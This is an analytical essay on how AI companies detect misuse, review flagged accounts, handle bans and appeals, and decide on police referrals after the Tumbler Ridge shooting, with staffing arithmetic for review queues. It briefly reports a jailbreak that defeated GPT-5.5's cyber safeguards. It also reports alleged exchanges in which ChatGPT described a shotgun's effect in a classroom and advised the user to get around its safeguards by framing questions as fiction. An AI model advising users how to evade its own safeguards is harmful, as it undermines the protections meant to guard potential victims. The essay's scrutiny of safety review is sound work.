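A different monitor checks for the model doing something its user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere. It can pause the work when it detects a serious problem, and in some products the user then acts as the reviewer, reading an explanation and deciding whether to continue. Users know better than anyone what they asked for, but they also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to dismiss the alarm too quickly.

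### From a flag to a closed account

Repeated alarms on one account can lead to a decision about the user. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to link several software flaws into one attack, or to get practical help with dangerous biology. Short of a ban, it can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict particular abilities or invite the user to apply for verified access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users flagged as high-risk.

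Requiring several alarms, as Apple planned, protects people less when the false alarms share a cause. A virologist asks about viruses every working day, so a monitor that wrongly flags one of these questions will probably flag others. Counting alarms could then single out people whose job is to study the danger. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of problem when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, calling account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where attackers and defenders use the same methods.

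An account can also belong to more than one person. Businesses build products on AI models through a programming interface, and one abusive customer can make the whole business look suspicious. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user so that OpenAI can act against one person. Anthropic links its warnings to misuse across the business's entire account. It also sometimes pauses an organisation for unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. Any of them can ask for a review.

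OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), which is mainly about violence, says that "trained personnel" assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. They look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because software may miss intent. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation.

But for cyber risks, OpenAI wrote in the same month that accounts above a threshold may go to automated review and only "in certain cases" to a person. The Astra card repeats this for biology and chemistry. OpenAI may handle violence differently, or "flagged" in the April statement may mean only cases that software has already selected for human review. OpenAI does not promise in either description that a person approves every ban.

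Anthropic provides less detail. Its Safeguards team designs the detection systems, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the classifiers as versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training. On its help page, Anthropic tells banned users that the team can investigate further if they appeal. It doesn't explain there or in its half-yearly enforcement figures whether anyone looks at a case before the ban. Neither these documents nor OpenAI's April statement gives the share of flags that human reviewers dismiss, the figure that would best show whether review changes anything.

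OpenAI tested its reviewers once, before releasing ChatGPT agent. It sent two days of red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process, and every active red-teamer reached the queue for human review. Staff examined the accounts and banned them all. This shows that the process can catch people who persistently try to misuse the model. But everyone in the test was behaving like an attacker, so a reviewer who banned every account without reading it would have scored just as well. The test would have been more informative if the queue had also included real virologists. Reviewers might also perform worse when attackers are rare, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare.

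### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes figures on account bans, appeals and reversals every six months. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
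|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 10.6% overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of bans that were wrong. More than 96% of banned users never appealed, and nobody knows how many of them had done anything wrong. Someone who was banned unfairly has more reason to appeal than someone caught running a scam, which would make the overturn rate higher than the share of wrongful bans. Other banned users may not bother to appeal, may not read the language of the form, or may open an account elsewhere. Appeal decisions can also uphold wrongful bans or overturn correct ones.

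Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than dangerous requests, including breaking its terms of service and signing up from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. A reversal may mean that a classifier misclassified a conversation, or that someone who signed up while travelling proved they live in a supported country. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so they can't be used to measure the accuracy of its misuse classifiers.

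The number of wrongful bans depends on two unknown quantities. If Anthropic never reverses a correct ban, then

wrongful bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of them succeeded, the 42,000 reversals imply about 93,000 wrongful bans, or 0.8% of all bans. If only a tenth appealed and half of those succeeded, the reversals imply 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7.4%. Both sets of assumptions are plausible and consistent with the published figures.

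Anthropic gives no reason for the 2026 rise alongside its figures. It may have begun counting more kinds of ban. In its two reports from 2025, it named only its Usage Policy as grounds for action, but by January 2026 it had added the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. The 1.45 million figure already appeared under that broader description, however, so the new wording alone can't explain the eightfold increase that followed. Anthropic may also have banned people on those grounds before it listed them.

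More users, stricter classifiers, a campaign against accounts from unsupported countries, or people creating accounts in bulk could each have contributed to the increase in bans. Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, which is weak evidence that many of the new bans affected people who wanted their accounts back. If most of the additional ten million bans had hit throwaway accounts, appeals should have grown much more slowly than bans. However, some operators of fake accounts appeal too.

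Reversals grew even faster, by a factor of about 25. At the previous overturn rate, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, but there were 42,000. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become better at admitting them, or started banning people for reasons that are easier to disprove.

### Banning first or reviewing first

One argument for automatic bans is the number of accounts involved. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans amount to about 63,000 a day. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 660 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. At the same speed, about 23 people could handle the appeals. Many bans also require no judgment about a person's intentions, and a reviewer would add little by repeatedly confirming that accounts came from unsupported countries.

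Automatic bans also mean fewer employees read private conversations, which can cover users' illnesses, marriages and money. When precision is low, most of the conversations that staff would read before a ban belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Users who appeal, by contrast, have asked the company to look. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it.

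Speed is a limited reason to ban users before human review, because an immediate ban prevents only the harm that a user would do between the flag and the reviewer's decision. Classifiers can still block individual answers during that time. If a biological attack takes weeks or months of questions, a one-day delay does little harm.

Blocking can fail. OpenAI reported that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that the final version worked. Attacks can also move quickly. In a supervised test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find an unknown flaw in a well-protected operating system and build a working attack on it. If someone had a working jailbreak for such a model,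 waiting a day for a reviewer could be a serious mistake.

The company can put the account into a stricter setting until somebody has looked at it, rather than banning it or doing nothing for a day. This keeps an attacker from using the abilities that made the delay dangerous, though an honest user also loses some answers for a short time.

Correcting mistakes afterwards works only if people appeal and somebody considers their appeals. Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than usual, but it lets banned users log in to delete their data and, with some restrictions, export it. They are therefore better off than Mark was when Google closed his account.

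Users of OpenAI's community forum have also complained about appeals. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe claims to recruit staff for security companies and to have lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' résumés that mentioned "penetration testing" and "exploit development". Tanwe says OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message, and suspected that no person had read the appeal. A staff member replied and moved the matter to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public. Nobody has verified the story or tanwe's claim that many others had the same experience.

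If the story is true, a person could have recognised the mistake within a minute by reading the prompts. But a person who had to clear 63,000 cases a day might not have had time to read them, and a hurried reviewer who saw "Cyber Abuse" beside the case could have confirmed it as readily as Skitka's students followed their aid.

The better policy probably depends on the reason for the ban. A company can reasonably ban a user before human review when the reason is a claim that the user can easily disprove, such as their location. Accusing someone of planning an attack requires a judgment about intent that classifiers are ill-suited to make, and a temporary restriction can remove most of the risk while a person reviews the case. Reviewing only these accusations first would take far fewer than 660 reviewers if they are a small share of all bans, which they may be. Anthropic could show whether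 they are by publishing the number of bans for each reason.

### Verified access for biologists and security researchers

Another way to reduce false alarms is to learn who the user is before judging what they ask. OpenAI planned a programme for biologists when it released ChatGPT agent, and by September 2026 it was running one for biology and one for computer security. Members get answers that the system withholds from other users.

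Ordinary safeguards block much of security researchers' work. To show that a flaw is serious, a defender often writes a "proof of concept", a small program that exploits it. In OpenAI's tests of defensive tasks, Astra completed 2.4% of the proofs of concept with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for verified defenders, which OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks on a company's own systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a separate test of more advanced requests, the verified settings still restricted most of them, and Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

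Checking a user's identity or employer provides independent evidence, because errors in the check have little to do with the words that trigger a classifier. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with exploits and 20 of them are malicious. Verification passes 90% of the honest users and 5% of the malicious ones in this example.

| | Honest users | Malicious users | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
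| Everyone | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Verified | 882 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Not verified | 98 | 19 | 16% |

The company can now give the verified group more freedom, and an alarm about someone in the unverified group is more likely to be correct than before. The proportions in the table are invented and assume that everyone applies. In practice, many honest users would never hear of the programme, so the unverified group would be larger and contain a smaller share of misusers than the table shows.

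The check doesn't reveal what a verified person will do later, and a criminal could steal a member's account. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring members and still blocks the most dangerous requests. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

Verification is harder for people who don't belong to an institution. OpenAI lets individual security researchers apply, but its biology programme is for organisations, so a retired virologist or a student working alone would still be subject to the standard safeguards. Advisers OpenAI consulted on GPT-5.5 recommended keeping much ordinary security research open to everyone, as long as it concerned the user's own systems, open-source software or a laboratory set-up, and produced things like patches and tests. That would help people who can't get verified, although a model often can't check whether a system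 belongs to the user.

Verified access also does little for people who never wanted the restricted abilities, such as a recruiter sorting résumés, who has no reason to apply for permission to write exploits.

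## When an AI company reports a user to the police, 2025–2026

An AI company needs stronger evidence to report a user to the police than to ban them, because it can restore an account it closed by mistake but can't undo a police visit. It will therefore sometimes ban users without reporting them, as OpenAI did in June 2025 with a user who went on to kill eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

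Jesse Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. Over several days in June 2025, she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. An automated system detected her account and sent it to human reviewers, according to a letter of 26 February to Canadian ministers from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

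On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at her former school before killing herself. Another 25 people were injured, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). The public learned of the June ban about ten days after the attack, from reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

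Van Rootselaar had also opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who came back, but it missed her. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users without explaining why the existing system had failed.

In June 2025, the alarm worked and people reviewed what had triggered it. Most of the dispute since has been about what they should have done next.

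### What remains disputed

Accounts differ on who decided against calling the police. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed calling and management declined, while Fortune (2026) reports that the dozen employees made the decision themselves. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, employees saw signs of possible real violence and argued for alerting the police, but leaders refused.

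British Columbia made a stronger claim when it sued OpenAI in September 2026. Its complaint alleges that the reviewers had judged Van Rootselaar a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It also alleges that Altman, the company's chief executive, was among those who overruled them. The province bases the claim about Altman on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). All three news accounts also rely on the Journal, so their agreement that staff debated a referral is not independent confirmation. O'Leary's letter gives the company's decision but doesn't mention any disagreement behind it.

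The conversations are also mostly secret. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack but refused to show them to the province. In September the magazine Mother Jones published details of alleged exchanges. In these, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The dates of these exchanges matter as much as their content, because the June reviewers could not have seen anything she wrote later on the second account.

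In its complaint, the province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Whether a call could have done so depends on what the police would have found and done eight months before the attack, which nobody has established.

### Evidence for a ban and evidence for a police visit

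To close an account, a company has to decide whether the user broke its rules. It can usually tell from the conversation alone, because some requests break the rules no matter what the user meant to do with the answer.

To decide whether to call the police, the company has to predict what the user will do. Someone who describes a school shooting in detail may be planning one, writing a novel, or trying to cope with frightening thoughts. The company seldom knows whether the person has a gun, has threatened a classmate, or is seeing a psychiatrist.

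A ban is easier to justify than a police referral, but it does very little to prevent an attack. The user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did, or make plans without a chatbot. A ban can also make the danger harder to detect, because the company can't see the user's later conversations unless it finds the new account. When a case falls just short of the threshold for a referral, reviewers may be seriously worried about violence and still respond with a measure that barely reduces the risk.

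OpenAI defended its decision not to report the user partly on privacy grounds. British Columbia answers that the company's privacy policy already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI was therefore free to report her, but that doesn't settle how much evidence it should have required.

### How OpenAI lowered its threshold

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI described a policy in 2025 under which it could refer a case to the police if a human reviewer found an imminent threat to others. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) added that the company might, in rare cases, involve the police when a teenager is in acute distress.

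OpenAI rarely reported users to the police. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to go through about ten cases and agree on criteria, according to Mint, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The company then typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. The company also worried that police turning up unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

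OpenAI later consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, and relaxed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing in the conversation. She added that under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI published the same change in its April 2026 statement on community safety. The standard is still an "imminent and credible" risk, but reviewers can now infer one from less evidence.

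O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the attack. But new criteria don't help with an old case unless somebody reopens it. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI in March 2026 to revisit every message it had flagged in the past year.

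OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. The comparison is uncertain because the earlier figure comes from unnamed sources, who may have counted differently. OpenAI gave no earlier figure. It also didn't say which countries' police received the reports, how many led to arrests, or how many conversations its reviewers had examined.

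The new total is still much smaller than the number of reports the company makes about child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter. OpenAI is required to report child sexual exploitation, but it sets its own threshold for reporting threats of violence.

OpenAI has promised a public report on violence and other safety issues every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or any other particular figure.

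Other companies have published less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them involving an alleged threat to its chief executive. He adds that Anthropic has published no threshold for making such reports. Brinsa is a consultant writing on his own website, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic would be.

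### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

In April 2026 Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Families of the victims began suing the following week in a US federal court, alleging negligence, wrongful death and a defective product. After 30 more plaintiffs joined, there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking the cost of a new school, among other damages, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The allegations are still unproven, and a ruling may depend on ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar as well as on the lack of a police report.

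The Canadian government first pressured OpenAI directly. The Express Tribune reported that Solomon called OpenAI's silence "very disturbing" and summoned its safety team to Ottawa. By 10 April, Canada's AI Safety Institute had obtained the company's protocols and was preparing a report on them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

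In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would need crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) explains that a chatbot would have to interrupt certain conversations and direct the user to human help, which is different from telling the police. Companies would also have to publish safety plans, with evidence that their measures work. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee was still studying the bill on 19 November.

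Bruno, a cybersecurity specialist, opposes a rule that would make companies report every disturbing conversation, but he also objects to a reporting threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. Geist likewise wants companies to disclose more about their decisions instead of reporting more users to the police (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

### How many harmless people would a lower threshold report?

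Suppose 200 million people use a chatbot, and 20 of them will discuss an attack with it and then carry one out within a year. The company can choose among four rules for calling the police, each broader than the one before. The numbers in the table are assumptions to illustrate the calculation, and "harmless" means only that the person would not have carried out an attack.

| Report a user who... | Attackers reported, of 20 | Harmless users reported | Harmless users per attacker | Extra harmless users for each extra attacker |
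|---|---|---|---|---|
| states a target, means and time | 4 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| shows signs of planning, with some details missing | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| describes violence repeatedly and in detail | 15 | 10,000 | about 670 | 1,800 |
| has any disturbing conversation about violence | 18 | 200,000 | about 11,000 | about 63,000 |

The last column matters most to a company deciding whether to lower its threshold. A company that moved from the second rule to the third would report five more attackers and 9,000 more harmless people, or 1,800 for each additional attacker. The third rule's average of about 670 is lower because it includes the attackers whom the second rule would have caught anyway.

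A report also doesn't always prevent an attack. If the police stopped half of the attackers reported to them, the third rule would lead to 3,600 extra reports about harmless users for each extra attack prevented. Many people would accept that if nearly all the reports ended with a short conversation. They might not if one in 1,000 led to a serious injury, because there would then be between three and four such injuries for each extra attack prevented.

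With 200 attackers instead of 20 and the same detection rates, every ratio would be one-tenth as large. A company can't look up the true number of attackers, because it seldom learns which of the people it reported would have attacked somebody, and it may never hear about attackers it failed to report.

### Why one shooting cannot set the threshold

People know about Van Rootselaar's account because she later killed eight people. If she had not attacked anyone, her account would have remained one of an unknown number that OpenAI banned without telling anyone. The case shows that the June 2025 threshold missed at least one attacker. Nobody can calculate the chance that a conversation like hers will lead to an attack without knowing how many harmless people had similar ones, and the case doesn't reveal that number.

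Mint also describes a teenager in Texas who asked ChatGPT to act out a shooting at his school. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. Employees debated telling the police, but leaders decided against it. As far as employees know, he has not committed any violence. His conversations, as reported, seem more specific than Van Rootselaar's in June. A reviewer guessing which of the two would attack a school could easily have chosen him.

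The Texas case doesn't prove that OpenAI was right to stay silent, since a decision's outcome doesn't show whether it was reasonable. Reporting the user might still have been sensible on the evidence available. OpenAI's statement that it would now report the June account has a similar weakness, because any company can adjust its criteria to include a case whose outcome it knows. The drawbacks appear only when reviewers apply the new criteria to everyone else.

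OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cited two news reports as support. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. According to Rijo, the farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

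The other report concerned cyberstalking in Florida. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину* describes what appears to be the same case. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, an employee reviewed the messages, and OpenAI told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun. These measures may well have protected her, though nobody can know whether he would have carried out his threats. Nor can we tell from two reports that led to court cases how often the other 200 or so were useful.

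For a fairer test, researchers would start with every account flagged during a given period, including those OpenAI chose not to report, and track what happened to the users. Attacks are so rare that researchers might still find only one or two, so they would also have to count more common outcomes, such as arrests for assault.

### What happens after a report

Threat assessment specialists try to work out whether someone who worries other people is moving towards violence. The US Secret Service, which developed much of the practice while protecting presidents, distinguishes between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats never act on them, and some attackers never threaten their targets. Assessors therefore look for behaviour such as acquiring weapons or watching a target, and ask people who know the person about recent losses and sources of support.

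In 2002 the Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 American school attacks. In about four out of five, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning something, but fewer than one in five attackers had threatened the target directly. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop expecting users to state a complete plan. But the study included only attackers, so it can't show how many pupils say similar things and do nothing.

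Schools in Virginia use a method developed by the psychologist Dewey Cornell, in which a team including school staff, a mental health professional and a police officer assesses each threat. In a field test published in 2004, teams handled 188 threats. They resolved 70% quickly as jokes or outbursts of anger and investigated the rest more thoroughly. Principals later reported that none of the threats had been carried out. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the teams prevented any violence.

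In 2012, Cornell and colleagues published a randomised trial in 40 schools. In schools with trained teams, pupils who made threats were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was far too small to measure an effect on shootings, but it does show that organisations can respond to a worrying statement without punishing the person or ignoring the statement.

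A police officer who receives a report from a chatbot company may have only a name and some messages, whereas the team at a school already knows the pupil. In May 2023, after the FBI passed on tips about online threats to attack a school, sheriff's deputies in Georgia questioned a 13-year-old boy and spoke to his father. The boy denied making the threats, and the deputies found no grounds for an arrest. Prosecutors say that sixteen months later he killed four people at Apalachee High School.

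Reports can also get lost. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI that a young man in Florida might attack a school. The FBI never sent the warning to its local office, and less than six weeks later he killed 17 people in Parkland.

These failures, like Tumbler Ridge, became famous because of how they ended. A Secret Service study published in 2021 examined 67 school attack plots that people discovered in time, often because someone noticed what the planner was saying and reported it. So a call to the RCMP might have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, or police might have done one interview and closed the file.

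### Reporting sooner or waiting

The best argument for reporting sooner is that the company holds only part of the evidence. The police can find out whether a user owns guns, and a school may know that the user, one of its pupils, has threatened a teacher. Such independent evidence can reveal a danger as well as rule one out. If the company waits until the conversation alone shows that an attack is imminent, nobody may ever put the evidence together. An early report also leaves more time for help that doesn't involve an arrest.

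The argument depends on the police investigating the reports, which gets harder as the number of reports grows. A detective with 20 reports a year can visit schools and speak to relatives, but one with 2,000 may only be able to read the messages. Lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could push AI companies to report more users to protect themselves from liability, as penalties have pushed banks to do with their customers.

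Reporting also exposes private conversations. People discuss violent thoughts with a chatbot partly because they would be ashamed to tell anybody else, and most will never harm anyone. A visit by armed officers can frighten or endanger someone in a mental health crisis. In some countries, the authorities may use such a report against someone whose only offence is political.

Some people will avoid conversations that they know could be reported to the police. Psychotherapists have faced this problem since 1976, when California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in 2014 and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists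 may have avoided dangerous patients. The finding is a reason for caution about mandatory reporting, but it can't predict the effect on chatbot users, because chatbots differ from therapists and the states that passed such laws could also have differed from the others in other ways.

A lower threshold could lose its benefit if it made attackers stop confiding in the chatbot. In the example with 20 attackers, the company reports 15 of them under the third rule. If a third of the attackers stopped confiding because of that rule, the company would report only ten, the same number as under the second rule, along with 9,000 more harmless people.

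On present evidence, OpenAI was right to stop expecting a complete plan before reporting a user to the police, because a person can be dangerous without typing a date and a place. Reporting every disturbing conversation would be much harder to defend. Choosing the right threshold between the two requires data on harmless users and police responses, which neither OpenAI nor its critics have published.

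### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

A company can also alert someone close to the user. This usually does less harm than a police visit, so it can be justified when danger is less likely. A parent can lock away a gun or call a doctor, and often knows whether a child's violent story was written for school.

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them of possible acute distress, sharing only the information they need to keep the child safe. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. In Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI's head of youth and families said that employees review all flagged content before a parent is notified, and that the company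 aims to send the notification within an hour.

Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested the alerts and published the results in October 2026. Its testers linked a dozen teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. They sent 607 prompts and received no timely alert, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*.

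OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. The group answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. If each of the 12 accounts had independently had a 50% chance of producing an alert, none would have done so in only about 1 in 4,000 tests. But a delay in activation could have prevented alerts for many accounts at once, so the result isn't a reliable estimate of recall. The test also didn't cover violence towards others or measure how often parents receive false alerts.

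Alerts can reach a parent only if the accounts are linked, and teenagers have little incentive to link them or give their real age, as Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* points out. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages from their behaviour. In another part of its test, Common Sense Media used accounts registered to adults to send 982 prompts containing signs of a teenage user, including statements that the user was 13, but OpenAI's system never moved those accounts to the teenage version. Semafor also reports that Meta has announced alerts for parents whose children discuss self-harm with its chatbot, while Anthropic requires its users to be adults.

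A parent may also be the person in danger. Van Rootselaar killed her mother first. In Massachusetts, prosecutors said a 17-year-old had discussed with ChatGPT ideas or fantasies about killing family members before the deaths of his mother and brother, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). An alert could warn the intended victim, or start a confrontation in a house where nobody else knows about the threat. A reviewer therefore has to consider whom the user has talked about harming before deciding whom to tell.

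OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user might need support. Because the user chooses the person in advance, this intrudes less on privacy than a message to the police. It will probably help people who fear what they might do and want somebody to step in, but someone determined to carry out an attack has no reason to name a contact.

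## How to design and test a review step

OpenAI can alert a parent within an hour only if a reviewer is free to read the flagged conversation in that time. This depends on how many alarms arrive, how long each takes to review and how many reviewers the company employs. The same three numbers limit every other decision about a review step.

### Staffing the queue

Suppose the service with ten million accounts checks all of them once a week, and 100 are dangerous in any given week. With 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, its detector flags 95 dangerous accounts and 99,999 harmless ones. At five minutes each, the work comes to

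100,094 × 5 / 60 ≈ 8,341 hours a week

8,341 / 40 ≈ 209 full-time reviewers

Almost all the work is in the first review. The second review covers only the 5,085 or so accounts that the first reviewer confirms, and it takes 11 more people.

The service needs 209 reviewers only if they read alarms during every paid hour. If holidays, training and breaks take a quarter of their time, it needs 278. At airports, the EU lets X-ray screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The paper adds that little is known about how performance changes over time. If account reviewers had to spend half of each shift on other work, the service would need about 417.

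The service can manage with fewer reviewers by ranking the alarms and reading only those with the highest scores. Suppose the top fifth contains 80% of the dangerous accounts. Reading it takes 42 people, but 19 dangerous accounts stay unread. These will often be unusual cases, because a detector tends to give low scores to kinds of danger that were rare in its training data, and they will probably score low again next week. One extra reviewer could read 480 randomly chosen low-scoring alarms a week and would find a dangerous account about every nine weeks.

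Grouping flagged messages by account saves work when a detector flags single messages. If each flagged account had three flagged messages on average, an ungrouped queue would hold about 300,000 items and need 626 reviewers at five minutes per item. A reviewer who reads an account's messages together can also see that they all concern, say, a university course. But a person who spreads dangerous questions over several accounts will look harmless in each, and reviewers may miss one dangerous employee in an account that a whole business shares.

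A slower, more accurate model can also check the alarms before people do. Suppose it forwards 90% of the dangerous accounts and 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewers then receive about 10,085 alarms, and 21 people can read them.

| What people read | Alarms a week | Precision of the queue | Reviewers needed | Flagged dangerous accounts nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 100,094 | 0.1% | 209 | 0 |
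| The top fifth by score | 20,019 | 0.4% | 42 | 19 |
| Accounts that a second model passes on | 10,085 | 0.8% | 21 | 9.5 |

With the second model, two reviewers in succession would confirm 69 dangerous accounts and 25 harmless ones. Precision would be 73%, compared with 24% without the second model, but the system would miss 31 of the 100 dangerous accounts instead of 23. These figures assume that the two models make different mistakes. If the second model was trained on the same labelled examples as the first and passes on half of the false alarms, the service would need 104 first reviewers rather than 21.

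Employing exactly 209 people to read every alarm would also be a mistake, because a queue grows sharply when reviewers have almost no spare time. At 12 alarms an hour each, they can read 100,320 a week, only 226 more than arrive. If a faulty update raises the number of alarms by 5% for one week, about 4,800 go unread, and the team needs 21 weeks to catch up. A team of 230 would finish that week with no backlog.

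Small teams have a further problem, since cases arrive in bunches. For one reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard result from queueing theory is

average wait = average time per case × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of working time that cases take up. Suppose a specialist in police referrals spends 30 minutes on each case. The average wait is half an hour when the specialist is busy 50% of the time, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. An urgent case could therefore wait more than a working day unless the service lets it jump the queue. Large teams suffer less from bunching, because somebody is usually about to finish.

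### When the reviewer repeats the detector's mistake

A reviewer who wrongly confirms only 5% of false alarms must be able to see something the detector missed. Suppose instead that the detector reacts to alarming words and that the same words mislead the reviewer, who confirms half of the false alarms. Precision after the first review is then

85.5 / (85.5 + 50,000) ≈ 0.17%

instead of 1.7%. A confirmation now multiplies the odds by 1.8 instead of 18, and ten times as many accounts go on to the second reviewer. The same person might be excellent at recognising ordinary harmless accounts. The service therefore has to measure false confirmations on harmless accounts that the detector has flagged.

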